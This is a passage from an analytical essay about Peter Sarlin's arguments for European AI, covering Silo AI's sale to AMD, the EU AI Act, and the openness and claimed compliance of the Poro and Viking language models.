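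In January 2026, Sarlin argued at the DLD conference in Munich that Europe should not only use AI but also build it in industries where Europe is already strong. He spoke alongside Andreas Liebl of appliedAI, a co-author of the 2022 survey, according to DLD's *Building Global Impact with European AI* (2026). The advice is narrower than his earlier call for large digital platforms, and it fits his previous work with manufacturers such as Rolls-Royce and Philips.

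Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, agrees that regulation isn't the main obstacle. He said in June 2026 that Europe's real problems were "compute, capital and energy" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*), and put Europe's share of the world's computing capacity at about 5%. In 2024, Sarlin had listed computing power among Europe's advantages. He may have been thinking of LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer on which Silo AI trained its models. LUMI was one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but it is a research machine and can't make up for a shortage of commercial data centres.

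### The sale to AMD

The obvious objection to Sarlin's argument is that he sold his own company to an American one. Jennifer Schenker, who interviewed him for The Innovator, told him that her first reaction to the $665 million sale was "Oh no", because another European company had gone to the Americans. Sarlin wrote in spring 2024 that the countries that make digital products collect most of the value. If so, it is hard to see how Europe gained from the sale a few months later.

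Sarlin replied that the sale was deliberate. Silo AI did not have to sell and was not looking for a buyer, but he thought it could "create even more value" as part of AMD. He said the company was never meant to be a fast-growing platform, and that it would keep its headquarters in Finland and help European companies even more than before. He told GOLD magazine that the sale also gave his researchers larger problems to work on.

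His best defence is the point about platforms. Silo AI mostly built AI for other companies' products, so the value of those products stayed with customers such as Philips and Allianz, whoever owned Silo AI. By his own theory, Europe would have lost more if an American company had bought the customers. But he also told Schenker that the founders had set out to build "Europe's flagship AI company". That aim makes it harder to describe Silo AI as just a supplier, especially since it had begun turning itself into a product business in 2022.

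The location of the headquarters is a weaker argument. Jobs, wages and skills can stay in Finland under an American owner, but the profits belong to AMD's shareholders, and AMD decides what Silo AI works on. Sarlin acknowledged part of this when he said Silo AI now had to make its customers succeed on AMD's hardware.

Sarlin also argued, in discussing Paris, that talented researchers often join American-owned laboratories but may later start European companies if those laboratories are in Europe. He gave Mistral and H Company, another French AI developer, as examples. By this reasoning, which also applies to Helsinki, a foreign owner can help a city keep its talent until the next generation of companies appears.

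His own career since the sale fits this pattern. He founded QuTwo and NestAI, and NestAI plans to have more than 50 engineers and researchers in Sweden during 2027 (Evertiq's *Peter Sarlins försvarsbolag NestAI expanderar till Sverige* (2026)). Åbo Underrättelser's *Peter Sarlin investerar i tillväxtbolag som jobbar för statliga VTT* (2026) reported in July that his investment company, PostScriptum, had invested in Semiqon, a Finnish maker of quantum computer components. In November, PostScriptum bought a majority stake in Brillian, a Finnish AI company whose clients include Siemens (Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin’s PostScriptum acquires majority stake in Brillian to accelerate global growth* (2026)).

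This evidence is encouraging but limited. It concerns one unusually successful founder, and the share of the money that came from the sale isn't public. It also doesn't show what Silo AI would have become as an independent company.

Regulation doesn't seem to have played a part in the sale of Silo AI. Sarlin did not mention it among his reasons, and the deal closed 11 days after the AI Act entered into force, when almost none of its duties applied yet. A lighter Act would probably not have kept the company under European ownership. A European technology company as large as AMD might have done so, if one had wanted to buy Silo AI, and Sarlin had been complaining about the lack of such companies.

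## Open and compliant models as a European advantage

In November 2023, Sarlin told VentureBeat that clients were worried about future rules and that Poro was compliant by design. Together, these remarks amount to a sales argument for European models. He named Allianz, Honda and Philips among his clients, and said the aim was for both Poro's training data and the model itself to comply. He also thought the most secure way forward was to go open source and "have full visibility into how these models have been built".

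Suppose an insurer spends months adapting and testing a language model to draft replies to customers' letters. If a new law or copyright ruling then makes the model unusable, the insurer has to start again. The insurer's lawyers can judge that risk beforehand if the supplier can show how it made the model. A free licence also lets the insurer keep its copy whatever the supplier does later.

This protection has limited value. If starting again would cost €2 million and the insurer sees a 10% chance of having to, removing the risk is worth €200,000. A rival model that would earn the insurer an extra €500,000 is still the better choice. So the argument is strongest when the law is uncertain and the models are about equally good.

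The law is less uncertain than it was in 2023. The Commission can order a model off the market, but the AI Act doesn't give customers a list of permitted models. Sarlin wanted clear rules, but they make compliance a weaker selling point. For example, the Act makes developers publish a summary of their training content, so a supplier stands out less by offering one.

In November 2023, negotiators had not yet agreed on the Act's rules for models, so nobody could have designed a model to meet them. By "compliant by design", Sarlin may have meant compliant with existing copyright and data-protection law, or with the rules he expected. In a news release quoted in Good News Finland's *Finnish consortium unveils first member of planned family of European LLMs*, he spoke of "overall compliance with regulation, data privacy and other vital concerns" without naming a law.

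Sarlin does not appear to have claimed that the AI Act itself gives Europe an advantage. In early 2025 he told The Innovator that Europe's competitiveness "hinges not on regulatory frameworks" but on building market-leading businesses. The Next Web's *AI model Poro sets new milestones for multilingual LLMs in Europe* (2024) quoted his commercial case for Poro, which was that European companies could build their own intellectual property on top of the model and keep the value in Europe. He didn't mention compliance in those remarks.

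### What Silo AI and the University of Turku published

Silo AI built its models with TurkuNLP, a language-technology research group at the University of Turku. The partners published the first checkpoints of Poro, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, when training was 30% complete (Silo AI, *Poro*, 2023), and released more until training finished. Checkpoints let researchers see how a model's abilities develop. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) found in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* that Poro beat the best earlier Finnish-only model on a Finnish test after only 10% of its training. Checkpoints are less useful to a buyer's lawyers, who mainly need to know where the data came from.

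The same paper, which Sarlin co-authored, lists every data source. About 13% of the text Poro processed in training was Finnish, slightly over half was English, and most of the rest was computer code. The team left out two collections from the National Library of Finland because copyright prevented it from sharing them, and removed the books category from its English dataset because of its copyright status. These exclusions are the most concrete evidence for compliance by design.

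They don't settle whether the rest of the data was lawful to use. About 84% of the Finnish text came from web crawls, and another 13% from discussion forums such as Reddit. Web pages can also be under copyright, and forum posts often contain personal data. In their description of the data, Luukkonen and colleagues mention filtering for quality and toxic content, but don't say how they handled personal data or publishers' objections to the use of their text. A buyer could therefore see what went into Poro but still had to judge the legal risk for itself.

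The Viking models followed from April 2024 and added Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Silo AI released them in three sizes, again with checkpoints and under the Apache 2.0 licence, but was less open about the data. The download page for the largest version, LumiOpen's *Viking 33B*, has 20 checkpoints but still says that full details of the dataset "will be published soon".

AMD Silo AI and its partners released Poro 2 in March 2025. They continued the training of Llama, a model from the US company Meta, instead of training a model from scratch. The table compares the largest model of each generation.

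| | Poro 34B | Viking 33B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | Finnish, English | Finnish, English, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic | Finnish, English |
| Starting point | From scratch | From scratch | Meta's Llama |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own licence |
| Training data | All sources listed | Main sources named, exact details unpublished | Fine-tuning data published, Llama's data undisclosed |
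| Training code | Public | None found by the index | Public |

Most of the details on Viking and Poro 2 come from the European Open Source AI Index, hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands. The index covers more than a dozen aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licence. This breadth matters because people disagree about what "open source AI" means, and *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats openness as "a multi-layer stack, not just a license". In July 2025 the index ranked Poro 34B fourth among popular text models. Viking was about two-thirds of the way down the list, below models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

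The European Open Source AI Index's *Viking* records no released training code, whereas Silo AI's *Viking 33B* describes the training framework as "fully open-source". Both can be true if the general framework is public but the scripts and settings for Viking are not. There is no such explanation for the data, and more than a year after the models came out, outsiders still couldn't check exactly what Silo AI had trained them on.

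Silo AI planned to cover all 24 official EU languages, but Poro and Viking cover only four of them, along with Norwegian and Icelandic. In June 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open model in all 24.

### A say in the rules

In early December 2023, around the time negotiators reached their deal on the Act, Silo AI hired Patrik Gayer as head of global affairs. He had led AI policy at Tesla and earlier advised Finland's defence minister. His job included working with governments and regulators. He described himself as a strong advocate of open-source technology.

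Sarlin explained the appointment by saying that principles for responsible AI were being drafted and that it was "crucial for Europe's competitiveness that the voice of European developers is heard". This gives regulation more weight than his 2025 remark does, but the two are compatible, because bad rules could hold European companies back even if good rules can't make them succeed. The appointment shows that Silo AI wanted influence over AI policy, but neither man named a change he wanted in the AI Act.

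### The case for openness and its limits

LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets and models, had made a fuller argument for open models earlier in 2023 in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It argued that openness lets researchers and authorities audit a model and find its risks, and lets small companies build products without depending on a few large firms. Organisations can also adapt an open model without sending private data to its developer, which matters to a bank or a hospital whatever the AI Act requires.

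In its letter, LAION asked Parliament to exempt open models from some rules where appropriate. It also called the definition of "general purpose AI" vague, and Sarlin has made a similar complaint. Sampo Pyysalo, the Turku researcher who worked on Poro, signed the letter. Sarlin did not, though Silo AI announced a partnership with LAION that November to add image processing to its models. The letter therefore shows what people around the project thought, not Sarlin's own views.

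Openness also removes a safeguard, because a developer can't take back a model it has published. If someone discovered that Poro repeats private information from its training data, Silo AI could release a corrected version but could not delete the copies others had already made. A company that offers its model only over the internet can correct it for every customer at once. LAION considered it a benefit that others can modify a released model, but they can also remove its protections. *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* explains that some experts wanted the Act to cover open models too, mainly because of the risk of misuse.

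Luukkonen and colleagues answered this concern for Poro by arguing that its release created no new class of risk, because a model of its size and training length was not at the frontier. That argument was reasonable for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as European models improve, which they must do to win customers from American and Chinese developers. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly warns against applying general arguments for open-source software to advanced AI models.

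Being able to inspect a model also does not prove that it is safe. Luukkonen and colleagues wrote that no filtering of training data is perfect, and that nobody should use Poro unmodified where it could significantly affect people's rights or well-being. A bank that wanted to use Poro in credit decisions would still have had to do most of the work.

### Competition from China

Openness does not set European models apart. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate open models, according to CFG, while Mistral does not compete at the frontier. Osborne (2025) notes in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the Act "explicitly recognises the value of open source". However, the Act's relief for open models does not depend on where the developer is based.

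*ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre were testing Chinese open models alongside American and European ones. This is the kind of public inspection that LAION had in mind, and it could reassure European customers about a Chinese model as easily as about a Finnish one.

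Europe could still stand out by publishing more than a model's weights. *Towards Open Foundation Models for Europe* (Pyysalo, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, from fully open ones, whose data and training process are also public. Pyysalo argues that people need to see how a model was trained before they can trust it. By that standard, Poro 34B had an advantage over most Chinese models.

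The difficulty is computing power. Pyysalo estimated that the leading fully open models had used less than a tenth as much as the leading open-weight ones. He called Poro "far from a frontier LLM", though good enough to build on. European developers could either start from weaker models or build on American and Chinese ones, and he considered both options bad.

He placed his hopes in OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project of 20 European organisations that Sarlin co-led when it began in February 2025. It aims to build fully open models that comply with EU rules, so it comes closer to what Sarlin described in 2023 than Viking or Poro 2 do. Pyysalo did not expect it to overtake OpenAI and said its success depended on getting enough computing power.

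Sarlin seemed relaxed about the competition. He told The Innovator that DeepSeek's new models were "not a big surprise" and that there was still plenty of room for innovation. He had never planned to compete directly with the largest developers, and told GOLD magazine that Silo AI had deliberately concentrated on specific industrial uses. In that market, a model that a company can document and adapt may be worth more than a slightly more capable one.

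### Whether customers choose compliance

No customer appears to have said publicly that it chose Poro or Viking because of compliance. The companies Sarlin named to VentureBeat were clients of Silo AI, but he did not say any of them used Poro. Later that month, Silo AI's *Europe’s Open Language Model Family Poro Extends Checkpoints, Languages and Modalities* (2023) said only that the company hoped transparency would add to clients' trust. Companies rarely explain such choices, so their silence doesn't prove that compliance was unimportant. Some buyers care about legal risk, at least in finished products, since the German medical tenders demanded compliance with every law that might apply.

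The Finnish public broadcaster Yle, which worked with Silo AI, comes closest to a customer of this kind. Its chief executive spoke of "trustworthy AI technologies", but she emphasised models that reflect Finland's languages and culture. Poro had a clear advantage there. In tests by Luukkonen and colleagues, it averaged 66 in Finnish, against 53 for a Llama model of similar size, although Llama led in English by 60 to 51. When they used GPT-4 to compare Finnish news texts written by the two models, it rated Llama's higher only 2% of the time. A Finnish company thus had a good reason to choose Poro that was unrelated to the law.

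Usage figures offer little support either. In August 2026, the download page for Viking 33B showed 292 downloads in the previous month. That is very few, though the count excludes the smaller versions and any copies that companies already had.

Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) covered a Mozilla report that found open models in general gaining ground on cost, capability and adoption. Those are reasons to choose an open model from any country.

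Mistral's success also suggests that customers don't insist on full transparency. The company was already worth €5.8 billion in late 2024. A year later, the European Open Source AI Index judged that the Mistral 3 models filled a gap for high-performance European models and helped users keep control of their data, but set no new standard for openness.

AMD Silo AI made a similar choice when it built Poro 2 on Llama. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* entry, the data behind Llama is "nowhere disclosed or documented". Llama gave the company a stronger starting point than it could have trained on its own, but the company could no longer show customers how most of the model had been made.
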